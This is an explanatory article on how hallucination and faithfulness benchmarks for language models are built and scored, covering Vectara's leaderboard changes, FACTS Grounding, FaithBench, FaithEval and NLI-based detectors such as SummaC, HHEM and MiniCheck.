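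When Vectara launched the new board, its chart of the 25 best models included only those with answer rates of at least 95%. This limits how much refusals can lower a model's hallucination rate, but doesn't eliminate the effect. A model might answer 95% of the articles and hallucinate in 5% of its summaries. If it would also have hallucinated on every article it refused, its rate over the full set would be almost 10%.

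A benchmark also needs a rule for recognising refusals. According to Tamber and colleagues, the original board treated any response of five words or fewer as a refusal. That rule catches empty answers, but a twenty-word refusal counts as a summary, and the detector may then mark it as hallucinated because the article does not support it. The new prompt tells models to respond with "I am unable to summarize this text" when a text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. The old rule would have missed this sentence, which has seven words. A fixed sentence is easier to detect, and it lets a designer include a few blank or garbled documents. Those documents need separate scoring because the correct response is to refuse, and a fluent summary is a serious failure.

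Refusals can affect the comparison between models even if no single model refuses much. According to the original board's documentation, only 831 of the 1,000 documents were summarised by every model, and Vectara calculated the rates over those 831. This scores all models on the same texts, but it discards 17% of the documents, and those may be unusual. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* page of November 2023 gave GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo the same rate of 3.0%. A note on the page, also quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation* (2024), attributed the tie to leaving out documents that other models had refused. Over all the documents, GPT-4 Turbo was about 0.3% worse.

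The figure of 831 summaries was probably out of date by August 2025. That month's table includes rates of 0.9% and 1.5%, and no whole number of summaries out of 831 rounds to either. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives more exact rates from the same leaderboard for three OpenAI models. These rates, 0.795%, 1.49% and 1.69%, match 8, 15 and 17 summaries out of 1,006. This kind of arithmetic is worth doing before reusing a published rate, because a page can still describe the old method long after the method has changed.

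Average length is a weaker warning sign than the answer rate. Google's Flan-T5-large wrote the shortest summaries on the August table, averaging 20.9 words, and hallucinated in 18.3% of them. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting averaged 96.4 words and hallucinated in 1.4%. Length is more useful for comparing models with similar hallucination rates, since the one that writes more has usually made more claims without more errors.

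### What changed in November 2025

Five of the models that Vectara named when it launched the new board also appear on the August table.

| Model | Old board, August 2025 | New board, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal reasoning) | Above 10% |
| Grok-4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | Above 10% |

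Vectara's announcement gives no exact figures for the last four. A commercial tracker lists GPT-5 at 15.1% and DeepSeek-R1 at 11.3% on the new board. These figures are second-hand but consistent with the announcement. If they are right, the two models changed places, and DeepSeek-R1's rate fell even though Vectara designed the new test to be harder. The labels leave some doubt about whether the same systems are being compared. The announcement does not specify which reasoning setting Vectara used for GPT-5, and the August table also lists a later version of DeepSeek-R1, at 7.7%.

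Even without exact figures, the table shows that no simple correction can convert rates on one board to rates on the other. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's rate rose by 0.4 points, while gpt-oss-120b's rose by at least 7.6. More than forty models had lower rates than Flash-Lite in August, but it ranked first on the new board.

It would be natural to put the shift down to longer and harder articles, but Vectara changed other parts of the test too.

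| Part of the test | Old board | New board |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000, median 217 words, mostly news | Over 7,700, up to 32,000 tokens, ten fields |
| Access to the articles | Public | Private |
| Prompt | Keep to the passage and cover the core information | Also bans inference and caps length at 20% |
| Detector | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM, with no version stated at launch |
| Rate taken over | Documents that every model summarised, according to the documentation | Articles that the model in question summarised |

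The length cap has a larger effect than Vectara suggests when it says that the new prompt "differs slightly" from the old one. The cap allows 43 words for a 217-word article. Nearly every model on the August table averaged more than that, and many averaged about twice as much. Under the new prompt, the same models would have had to write quite different summaries even of the old articles.

The detector probably changed as well. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software company's profile of the project from May 2026, identifies it as HHEM-2.3. The announcement describes it only as Vectara's commercial detector, so the switch could have come at the launch or in the months after. It is also unclear which version the old board used. Its documentation lists the commercial version of HHEM-2.1, while Tamber and colleagues say that it used HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download.

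An earlier upgrade shows how much a change of detector can affect scores. The board used HHEM-1.0 in November 2023 and HHEM-2.1 by August 2025. Four models have identical answer rates and average summary lengths in both tables, so Vectara very likely scored the same stored summaries again. GPT-4's hallucination rate fell from 3.0% to 1.8% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 3.5% to 1.9%, while Llama 2 70B's rose from 5.1% to 5.9% and Llama 2 7B's doubled from 5.6% to 11.3%. Some of this may come from a change in which documents counted, but that is unlikely to explain a doubling.

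Vectara's own breakdowns show that rates on the new board rise with the length and complexity of the articles while the prompt and detector stay the same, which is some evidence that the new articles raised the rates. But a detector may also make more mistakes on long or technical texts and mark accurate summaries as hallucinated. To find out how much each change contributed to increases like GPT-5's, Vectara would have to run the same models on both sets of articles with both prompts, and score every summary with both detectors.

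Outsiders cannot run this experiment because the new articles are private. Developers could train their models on public articles, deliberately or by accident, and DEV.co says Vectara withholds the new ones to prevent this overfitting. The old board's articles and summaries were public, so a sceptic could check whether a summary that HHEM had flagged was wrong.

The company also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations, and it offers both at the end of its announcement of the new board. One of its own models, Mockingbird-2-Echo, had the fifth-lowest rate on the August table, at 0.9%. This doesn't show that the rates are wrong, but Vectara selects the articles, writes the prompt, supplies the detector and enters its own model, so a buyer should want confirmation from another source. The cheapest check is to have people label a sample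 of summaries of the buyer's own documents.

### Requiring an answer to the request

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Jacovi and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses the problem of models that say very little. Each example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a user request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to rely only on the document. Jacovi and colleagues released 860 of the 1,719 examples and kept 859 private, so that outsiders can inspect some of the material and model developers can't train on the rest.

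Language models grade the answers in two stages. They first disqualify any answer that does not adequately address the request. They then count a remaining answer as accurate only if the document supports every claim in it. Tamber and colleagues report that the original judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each judge produces a score for the model under test, and the benchmark averages the three scores. Using judges from three companies reduces the effect of any bias a judge has towards its own family of models. Galileo's Hallucination Index, another leaderboard of this type, relied on GPT-4o alone.

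The first stage of FACTS Grounding disqualifies replies that don't adequately answer the user's request, even if the document supports them. Suppose a user supplies the Halden report and asks how the company grew in 2025 and what this might mean for a supplier. The report fully supports the reply "Halden sold 4,200 pumps in 2025", but the reply is almost useless. It would still pass a test that checked only for support, and would do so more reliably than a full answer, which contains more claims that could be wrong.

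The first stage can lower a score substantially. Suppose a model gives full answers to 80 of 100 requests and evasive replies to the other 20, and 8 of the full answers contain something unsupported. Judged on support alone, the model scores 92%. Adding the first stage lowers its score to 72%, because the evasive replies count as failures and the denominator is still all 100 requests. Refusals also count as failures, whereas Vectara's rate leaves them out.

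The check depends on a language model's judgment of what is adequate, and a short answer that barely passes still has some advantage over a thorough one. A model could also score low because it ignores requests or because it invents things, so a developer needs the number of disqualified answers as well as the final score to know which to fix. Since a FACTS Grounding score is the share of answers that pass, subtracting it from 100% does not give a hallucination rate comparable with Vectara's.

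People use models with documents for more than summaries and long answers. RAGTruth, published by Niu and colleagues in 2024, contains nearly 18,000 labelled responses to tasks that include summarising news, answering questions from retrieved passages, and describing a business from a structured record. Annotators marked the unsupported parts of responses from models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Developers have used the collection to test and train detectors. Vectara trained its detector HHEM-2.1-Open partly on RAGTruth's training set, so the detector may look more accurate on RAGTruth than on a firm's own files.

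A benchmark has to treat missing information differently in each of these tasks. When a news article omits something, a summary can leave it out too. When retrieved passages do not contain the answer to a question, the faithful response is to say so, and a benchmark that discards all refusals loses its evidence that a model can do this. In a structured record, a field for parking might be empty because the business has no parking or because nobody filled it in. A model that writes "there is no parking" has assumed the first, so the designer has to decide before labelling begins whether an empty field supports that sentence.

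## Labelling statements that are true but not in the document

True additions and corrections meet the standard of factual accuracy but fail the standard of faithfulness. A *true addition* is a true statement that the document lacks, such as the sentence placing Halden's head office in Hull. A *correction* is a true statement that contradicts an error in the document, such as the sentence giving May as the Leeds factory's opening date. If a benchmark has no written rule for these cases, annotators will make up their own, and the hallucination rate will depend partly on who did the labelling.

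A *strict* rule counts every unsupported statement as an error, while a *lenient* rule accepts true background information. The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose annotators check 100 summaries from each. For the first model, 6 summaries contain a false addition and 9 contain only true additions, so its hallucination rate, counted per summary, is 15% under the strict rule and 6% under the lenient one. For the second model, 8 contain a false addition and 2 contain only true additions, so its rates are 10% and 8%.

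### The strict rule

*Averaging Bias* (2026) gives a strict rule to an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade another model's output. The judge receives a document and one sentence from a summary, and must reject the sentence if it adds information, contradicts the document or draws an unsupported inference. The judge accepts paraphrases and anything the document "trivially" entails (a text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is). If in doubt, the judge must reject the sentence. This counts every borderline sentence as an error, so it can raise a benchmark's error rate even when the summaries are unchanged.

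Strict rules differ on how much inference they allow. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied texts, also forbids outside information but accepts any valid deduction from the texts, including one that combines several passages. The figure of 13 to 14 pumps per Halden employee would pass under that rule, but under the *Averaging Bias* instructions it would pass only if the judge considered the division trivial.

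The best practical reason for a strict rule is that annotators need only the document, so they don't have to research each addition, and their labels stay valid when the world changes. For many private documents, there is no alternative. Suppose a patient's record lists type 2 diabetes but no medication, and a summary says that the patient takes metformin. This may well be true, since doctors often prescribe metformin for this condition, but an annotator can't check. A doctor who relies on the summary may assume that someone recorded the prescription.

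Even an addition that anyone can verify may mislead a reader about what the document says. For example, a summary of a lease might mention a right that the law gives all tenants. The tenant does have that right, but a lawyer checking the lease's terms would wrongly conclude that the lease grants it. The strict rule therefore suits contracts and medical records.

A true addition also shows that the model was drawing on its memory, which may be wrong next time. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests for this in question answering by asking the same question with two versions of a text, one with the key information and one without it. A faithful model answers from the first version and abstains on the second. If it answers the second correctly, the paper treats this as a possible sign that it relied on memory, whereas a factuality test would give the answer full credit.

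### The lenient rule

Maynez and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had not agreed whether summaries could contain true statements that were not in the document. They wrote that "hallucinations in summarization are acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that are factual given the document and its background knowledge. They argued that a good summary is written for a particular audience and may need to explain things that the original writer took for granted.

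Cao, Dong and Cheung developed this argument in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. In one of their examples, an article about the migrant crisis refers only to "Mr Juncker", but the summary generated by BART, the system they studied, refers to European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article gave neither his first name nor his office, but both were correct, and many readers would need them. The lenient rule therefore often suits explanatory summaries for newcomers or foreign readers.

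To find out how often such additions were true, Cao and colleagues extracted 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities from 800 BART summaries of BBC articles. Two of the researchers and three graduate students first checked whether the article supported each entity. If it did not, they looked for evidence elsewhere, often in Wikipedia or Google Search.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
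| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misuses information from the article | 55 | 1.9% |

The annotators agreed well (Fleiss's kappa of 0.81). Excluding the 55 entities that resulted from misusing the article, 441 of the 862 unsupported entities (51%) were true. This is far above the shares of true content that Maynez and colleagues found for earlier systems, though they judged whole summaries rather than single entities. The 51% may be slightly low because the annotators counted an entity as non-factual when they found no evidence either way.

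The paper also describes an automatic way to separate true from false additions without looking anything up. A language model without access to the article estimates how likely an entity is to appear in the summary, and another model makes the same estimate with the article. Cao and colleagues expected the two estimates to differ little for a false entity. Their classifier takes both probabilities and whether the entity appears in the article, and compares them with the same features of 20 similar labelled examples.

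On the test set, the classifier correctly labelled 91.0% of entities as true or false, compared with 81.3% for a baseline that used only word overlap with the article. It was hardly better than the baseline at identifying whether the article supported an entity, with 93.1% correct against 92.9%. The probabilities therefore helped mainly with truth. But they measure how expected an entity is, so the method could label a widely repeated mistake as true.

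Cao and colleagues then used the lenient rule to train a summariser. They penalised it for entities that the classifier labelled false but not for those it labelled true, and the resulting summaries were more factual without copying more from the articles.

The results also show that the lenient rule is risky, because about half of BART's additions were not known to be true and readers of the summaries could not tell which ones. A benchmark that uses this rule should report how many additions a model makes and what share are true, since a model that adds very little can have the same hallucination rate as one that adds a lot, mostly correctly. The benchmark also needs a rule for additions that nobody can verify. If annotators could not confirm the additions in 3 of the 9 summaries in the earlier example, the lenient rate would be 6% or 9%, depending on whether those 3 counted as hallucinated.

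### Labels for borderline cases

A benchmark can also record the disputed cases under separate labels. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *FaithBench*, using four labels for 750 summaries. Ten models had each summarised the same 75 short passages. Most of the team worked at Vectara, and the passages and summaries came from its original leaderboard.

- *Consistent*: the passage supports the summary.
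- *Benign*: clearly a hallucination, but one that a reader would accept or welcome because world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it. In one example, the passage gives the price of "Tesla's Model S" and the summary says that Tesla makes the car.
- *Questionable*: people may reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination. For example, a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late.
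- *Unwanted*: a hallucination that is not benign. It is *intrinsic* if the passage contradicts it, and *extrinsic* if it is "neither supported by the passage, nor inferrable from it, nor factual".

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect stretches of text, labelled each one and explained why. At least two annotators labelled each summary, first independently and then again after discussing their disagreements, but they did not have to agree. Each summary took the most severe label it received, with benign the least severe, then questionable, then unwanted.

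Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.749 with two categories, "consistent" and "unwanted". It was 0.679 with "benign" as a third category, and 0.582 with "questionable" as the third category and "benign" counted as "consistent". In the first round, agreement was as low as 0 in some cases, and discussion raised it considerably. The published figures were presumably calculated after the discussion, so they overstate how well people working separately would agree.

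The paper gives rates for each model, from which it is possible to work out the totals.

| Label | Summaries | Share of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 424 | 56.5% |
| Questionable | 77 | 10.3% |
| Benign | 74 | 9.9% |
| Consistent | 175 | 23.3% |

These shares are much higher than one should expect from ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries the automatic detectors had disagreed about. Those detectors' accuracy on the finished benchmark was close to chance. Taking the most severe label also raises the unwanted share.

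The choice of rule still changes the order of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48.0% of its summaries, and Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, had them in 65.3%. When benign and questionable hallucinations also count, the figures are 82.7% for Claude and 80.0% for Phi-3-mini. Claude drops from joint third to seventh of the ten models, mainly because the worst hallucination in 21.3% of its summaries was benign. Claude might therefore suit a buyer who wants background explained better than one who wants the text restated.

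The definition of unwanted extrinsic hallucination makes a test of faithfulness depend partly on facts outside the source. Annotators were told not to confuse "faithful" with "factual", which makes sense when they are deciding which text to mark. But to label an addition benign or unwanted, they have to know whether it is true. If Halden moved its head office from Hull to York, the same sentence about Hull would change from benign to unwanted, even though the report and the summary had not changed. The unwanted rate therefore combines contradictions of the passage with false additions.

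The category of unwanted extrinsic hallucinations also includes additions that no one can check. In one example, the passage says "I ordered a pizza from downstairs" and the summary says the pizza is yummy, which may be true. In practice, then, "nor factual" means that the annotator has no reason to believe the statement.

### A more exact definition of the gray area

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, objected that the labels "benign" and "questionable" depend too much on the annotator. They gave examples of labels they considered mistaken. In one, a passage said the Booker Prize was in its 46th year, and a summary called it the 2014 prize. All the FaithBench annotators marked this consistent, although working out the year requires outside knowledge. The paper lists only a few such cases, so it doesn't establish how common they are.

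Their replacement defines the labels by what an annotator needs to verify a sentence. Let *D* be the document, *E* external knowledge of the world and *s* a sentence in the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬*s* means that *s* is false.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | *D* ⊨ *s* |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* |
| Out-Dependent | *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* and *E* together ⊨ *s* |
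| Fabricated | *D* does not contradict *s*, and *D* and *E* together ⊭ *s* |

A supported sentence is labelled explicit if the document contains an equivalent of everything in it, and implicit if not. A sentence is labelled *Ambiguous* if different readings would give it different labels. For example, one summary says that a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

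Ding and colleagues' example of an Out-Dependent sentence is that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The article says only that he collected six green jackets, so a reader has to know that the Masters winner receives one. Someone who follows golf might not notice that the sentence depends on outside knowledge. The researchers therefore required annotators to cite a reliable web page for each Out-Dependent label, and saved the pages so that others could check the decision.

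Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries of FaithBench documents, including new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. About 74% of the sentences were supported by the document, 15% were fabricated or contradicted it, 9% were Out-Dependent and under 1% were ambiguous. The hallucination rate per sentence is therefore about 15% under a lenient rule that excludes Out-Dependent sentences and 24% under a strict rule that counts them.

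The difference was much larger for GPT-5. About 6% of its sentences were fabricated or contradicted the passage, and another 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Its rate would therefore be about 6% under the lenient rule and as much as 22% under the strict one. The prompt had told every model to stick to the passage, so GPT-5 added background without being asked for it.

One weakness of the Out-Dependent label is that it covers two kinds of statement. The sentence about Nicklaus and the green jackets uses outside knowledge to interpret something in the document, while the one about Halden's head office in Hull adds a new fact. An editor might accept the first kind and reject the second, so a benchmark for that editor would need to split the label.

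Ding and colleagues also asked language models to apply the labels. GPT-5 separated faithful from unfaithful sentences with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 82.5% when the Out-Dependent and ambiguous sentences were excluded. Giving it the saved web pages raised this to 83.6%. But all the models they prompted missed many of the Out-Dependent sentences, usually labelling them faithful. A benchmark with a strict written rule may therefore be lenient in practice if a language model does the grading.

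The safest approach is to have annotators record why each statement fails (contradicted, absent but true, absent and false, or absent and impossible to check), not only whether it does. The designer can then publish a strict rate and a lenient rate from the same labels. Recording the reasons takes more work, because someone has to research every statement that isn't in the document, but a designer who records only pass or fail can't calculate the other rate later without labelling everything again.

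### When the document is wrong

Ding and colleagues assume that the document and the world do not contradict each other, which excludes statements that correct the document. Without that assumption, a sentence can fit the definitions of both contradicting and Out-Dependent. For example, the Halden report rules out May as the opening date, so a sentence that gives May is contradicting, but it also meets the condition for Out-Dependent because external knowledge supports it.

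FaithBench has a similar overlap between its unwanted and benign categories. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell and a summary that says it is odourless. They call the summary a hallucination even though it is factual. Its claim is intrinsic and unwanted because the passage contradicts it, but world knowledge supports it, as the definition of benign requires. The page for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* has a similar pair for visitors to try, in which the source says that Berlin is the capital of France and the output says Paris. The page describes the output as "factual but hallucinated".

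A designer therefore needs one rule for additions and another for corrections. Applied to the Halden report, the main options give these results.

| Rule | Head office in Hull (true addition) | May (correction) | March (copied error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Error | Error | Accepted |
| Lenient on additions only | Accepted | Error | Accepted |
| Lenient on additions and corrections | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
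| Factuality | Accepted | Accepted | Error |

The second row is probably the best version of the lenient rule for most summaries, because it allows helpful background but does not let the summary silently change what the document says. A drawback of the third row is that two summaries can give different opening dates and both pass.

Some benchmarks include deliberately false statements in the text. If no model would have learned such a statement as fact, an answer that matches it very likely came from the text and not from memory.

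*FaithEval* (2024) includes about 1,000 questions, each with what it calls a *counterfactual context*. The questions came from multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, and for each, GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, for instance that wood is magnetic. The prompt told the model under test to answer "using only the information provided in the context", and the scoring counted the wrong answer supported by the context as correct.

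With no context, GPT-4o chose the true answer to 96.3% of the questions. With the invented evidence, it chose the planted answer to only 47.5%, while people given a sample of the same material scored 95%. Each question had three to five options, so random guessing would have matched the planted answer 20% to 33% of the time. Bang and colleagues report that models often reverted to common knowledge on this test. The study covers 18 models released by September 2024, so its scores don't show how current models perform.

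There is also some doubt about the test's contexts, because its creators accepted any context that contained all the words of the planted answer, and only 68.9% contained the answer as a phrase. They say that most models showed the same gap on the contexts that did.

A high score shows that a model will follow a text over its own memory when told to. This ability is useful when the text is the authority, as with a company's new pricing rules or the plot of a novel. The score is weaker evidence of how the model handles ordinary errors in documents. A model might treat the claim that wood is magnetic as a trick because it is so odd, but a March opening date looks plausible even if it is wrong. A firm that wants to know whether a model preserves its clients' misprints would learn more by planting plausible ones, such as a changed date or total in a report on a well-known company.

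A developer might not want the highest possible score, because following the text is harmful when the text is unreliable. A chatbot that searches the web will sometimes retrieve satire, outdated advice or deliberate falsehoods, and if it follows them, it could tell a student that water freezes at 100 degrees Celsius. *RECALL*, a benchmark built for this situation, also gives models texts with false information, but it tests whether they can tell what is reliable, so following the text can lower a model's score.

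Improving a model's factual accuracy can also make it less faithful to the context, as Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* A good model would follow the text in some situations and question it in others, but it needs instructions or other clues to tell which situation it is in. FaithEval doesn't test whether a model makes this distinction, because its prompt always includes an instruction to use only the context.

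*aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and rewards strict adherence to the context even when the context is flawed. Because the score appears in a safety report, a buyer could easily assume that a high-scoring model resists false information, when it earned the score by repeating false information from the context.

For many uses, the best response is to report what the document says and point out the suspected error separately. A summary for Halden's auditor could say that the report gives March 2025 as the opening date, and add a note that other records give May. A benchmark that requires the report to support every sentence would count the note as a hallucination. Benchmark designers can allow such notes by asking for them in a separate field, then scoring the summary for faithfulness and checking the notes for truth.

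## Detecting unsupported statements automatically

People can't label every output in a large benchmark. Running 50 models on Vectara's 7,700 articles would give up to 385,000 summaries, while FaithBench's eleven annotators labelled 750. Most benchmarks therefore rely on a detector, either a small trained classifier or an LLM judge. The published hallucination rate is then the share of outputs the detector flags, which can differ from the share a careful reader would flag.

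### Natural language inference

Many trained detectors build on natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying how two texts are related. The *premise* is the text taken as given, and the *hypothesis* is the statement to check. An NLI model divides a probability of 1 among three labels: *entailment* (the premise makes the hypothesis true), *contradiction* (the premise makes it false), and *neutral* (the premise does neither).

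Suppose the premise is "Halden Pumps opened its second factory, in Leeds, in March 2025." A good NLI model should give these verdicts.

| Hypothesis | Verdict | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Leeds factory opened in March 2025. | Entailment | Yes | No |
| The Leeds factory opened in May 2025. | Contradiction | No | Yes |
| Halden's head office is in Hull. | Neutral | No | Yes |
| Halden's head office is in Paris. | Neutral | No | No |

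A faithfulness test only checks whether the document supports the statement, so it combines contradiction and neutral into one category. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as hallucinated if it contradicts or misinterprets the document, or if it can't be verified from the document. A changed date and an invented head office both mislead someone who reads a summary to learn what a report says. A designer can still report contradiction and neutral separately, and they match the survey definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, respectively.

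The table also shows why NLI can't measure truth. The statements about Hull and Paris get the same verdict because the premise doesn't mention a head office, but only one of them is true. If Halden corrected its report to say May, the verdicts on the two dates would swap, even though the actual opening date would be the same.

Valjakka and colleagues tested NLI as a measure of truth in a benchmark. They gave a large NLI model the stored reference answers as the premise and a chatbot's full answer as the hypothesis. The model flagged more than 95% of the answers from each of three chatbots, while the human annotator had found factual errors in 38% to 51%. Over 98% of the model's mistakes were false alarms. Even when they used the human labels to choose the best cut-off for each chatbot, the model's agreement with the annotator was modest (a kappa between 0.22 and 0.40).

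### Splitting up long documents

Researchers who first applied NLI models to summaries got poor results. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to a mismatch in length, since most NLI training examples are pairs of single sentences rather than documents and summaries. In one example, an NLI model was given a whole document and a three-sentence summary. It assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

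Their method splits the document and the summary into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pairing of a document sentence with a summary sentence. The same example has four document sentences and three summary sentences, so this produces twelve entailment probabilities.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
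| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The method takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support any one document sentence gives to that summary sentence, and averages these values. If *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, the score is (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ. In this example, the score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would be 0.985.

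Averaging sentence scores makes one unsupported sentence harder to detect in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the average is 0.89, and a cut-off chosen on short summaries could let the summary pass. If a benchmark fails a summary for any unsupported sentence, the lowest sentence score fits that rule better than the average, but then a single mistake by the NLI model could fail a good summary.

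Scoring one document sentence at a time also misses support that is spread across several. "Halden, with 310 employees, sold 4,200 pumps in 2025" is faithful to the Halden report, but the staff and sales figures come from different sentences, so neither sentence entails the whole statement. Pronouns cause a similar problem, because "It opened its second factory" doesn't identify the company when read alone.

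Laban and colleagues tested the method on six collections of labelled summaries, including the one by Maynez and colleagues. The method's balanced accuracy was 72.1%, where guessing gives 50%. A version that learned to use all the scores in a column, rather than only the highest, reached 74.4%, while the best earlier method reached 69.4%. Laban and colleagues counted added information as inconsistent even when it was accurate, so these figures measure agreement with a strict rule.

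The benefit of splitting the document depended on the NLI model. With a model trained on one standard dataset, scoring summary sentences against single document sentences instead of the full text raised balanced accuracy from 57.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on a fact-checking dataset, splitting lowered balanced accuracy slightly, from 73.1% to 72.1%. The problem caused by the mismatch in length therefore depends partly on the model's training, and a detector trained on longer texts may not need the document split.

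Splitting still helps small models that can process only a limited amount of text at once. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, ran an NLI model on an ordinary laptop to check summaries of documents with a median length of 3,458 characters. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random hallucinated summary as more suspect than a random faithful one (0.5 is chance).

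| What the NLI model read | AUC |
|---|---|
| First 800 characters of the document | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| Whole document in 800-character pieces, lowest sentence score | 0.633 |
| Whole document in 800-character pieces, average sentence score | 0.683 |

At 3,200 characters the input was usually longer than the model was configured for, and the model's verdicts got worse. Reading the document in pieces took about twenty times as many model runs. A detector that reads only the beginning of a document will tend to treat faithful statements about the rest as unsupported, so users need to know how much text a detector can read and what happens to the excess.

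### HHEM and MiniCheck

Vectara's HHEM and the MiniCheck family are classifiers trained specifically to check text against a document, using different examples from those used to train general NLI models. They return a single probability of support instead of an NLI model's three verdicts, so they don't show whether an unsupported statement contradicts the document or only adds to it.

A general NLI model is trained mostly on short pairs of sentences, and one common training set consists of image captions. HHEM-2.1-Open was trained partly on RAGTruth's human labels, though Vectara keeps the rest of its training details confidential. MiniCheck's developers had too few human labels, so they used GPT-4 to create hallucinated examples. Despite this different training, both detectors still check a statement against the document they are given, so neither tests whether the statement is true.

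Their main advantage is that they need little computing power. HHEM-2.1-Open has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the largest MiniCheck has 7 billion, so they can be run on many thousands of summaries. Tamber and colleagues compared these models with prompted language models on four sets of human-labelled summaries. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy when judging whole summaries.

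| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason first | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini at high reasoning, FACTS Grounding prompt | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

AggreFact's summaries came from older systems such as BART, and even there every detector got about a fifth of cases wrong.

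Checking a summary one claim at a time doesn't reliably improve detection. When Tamber and colleagues had another model split the summaries into claims, HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy rose from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench but fell from 69.4% to 60.9% on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries. Splitting can make an error in a long summary easier to detect, but it can also remove context that a claim needs.

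### LLM judges on FaithBench

An LLM judge reads a prompt containing the document, the summary and a definition of "supported", then writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. It needs no special training and can explain its verdict.

Every detector did poorly on FaithBench in its original evaluation. On the first version, which had 660 summaries, Bao and colleagues counted both unwanted and questionable hallucinations as errors. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 57.7%, and HHEM-2.1 had 55.7%. Three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44.9%, which is worse than guessing.

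These figures don't measure performance on ordinary summaries, because FaithBench uses passages on which detectors had given conflicting results, so at least one detector was wrong each time. MiniCheck wasn't used to select the passages and still did little better than chance, so they are probably hard for detectors in general.

The treatment of borderline cases also affects the scores. With the same style of prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.3% in the original evaluation and 62.5% in the later one by Tamber and colleagues, which excluded the benign and questionable summaries, although it also used more passages and took the majority label instead of the most severe one.

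### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve the judge by giving it examples of errors in other summaries of the same passage. Their system, FaithJudge, uses FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each passage. To assess one summary, the judge reads the other nine, along with the errors that annotators marked in them, and then decides whether the summary is consistent with the passage.

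With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the same model without the examples. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries labelled unwanted (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 labelled consistent (87%). With more examples, it caught more hallucinations but also raised slightly more false alarms. Adding votes from other models didn't improve on o3-mini alone.

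The 84.0% excludes the summaries that people found hardest to classify. When Tamber and colleagues counted benign and questionable summaries as inconsistent, balanced accuracy was 77.6% with examples and 65.2% without them.

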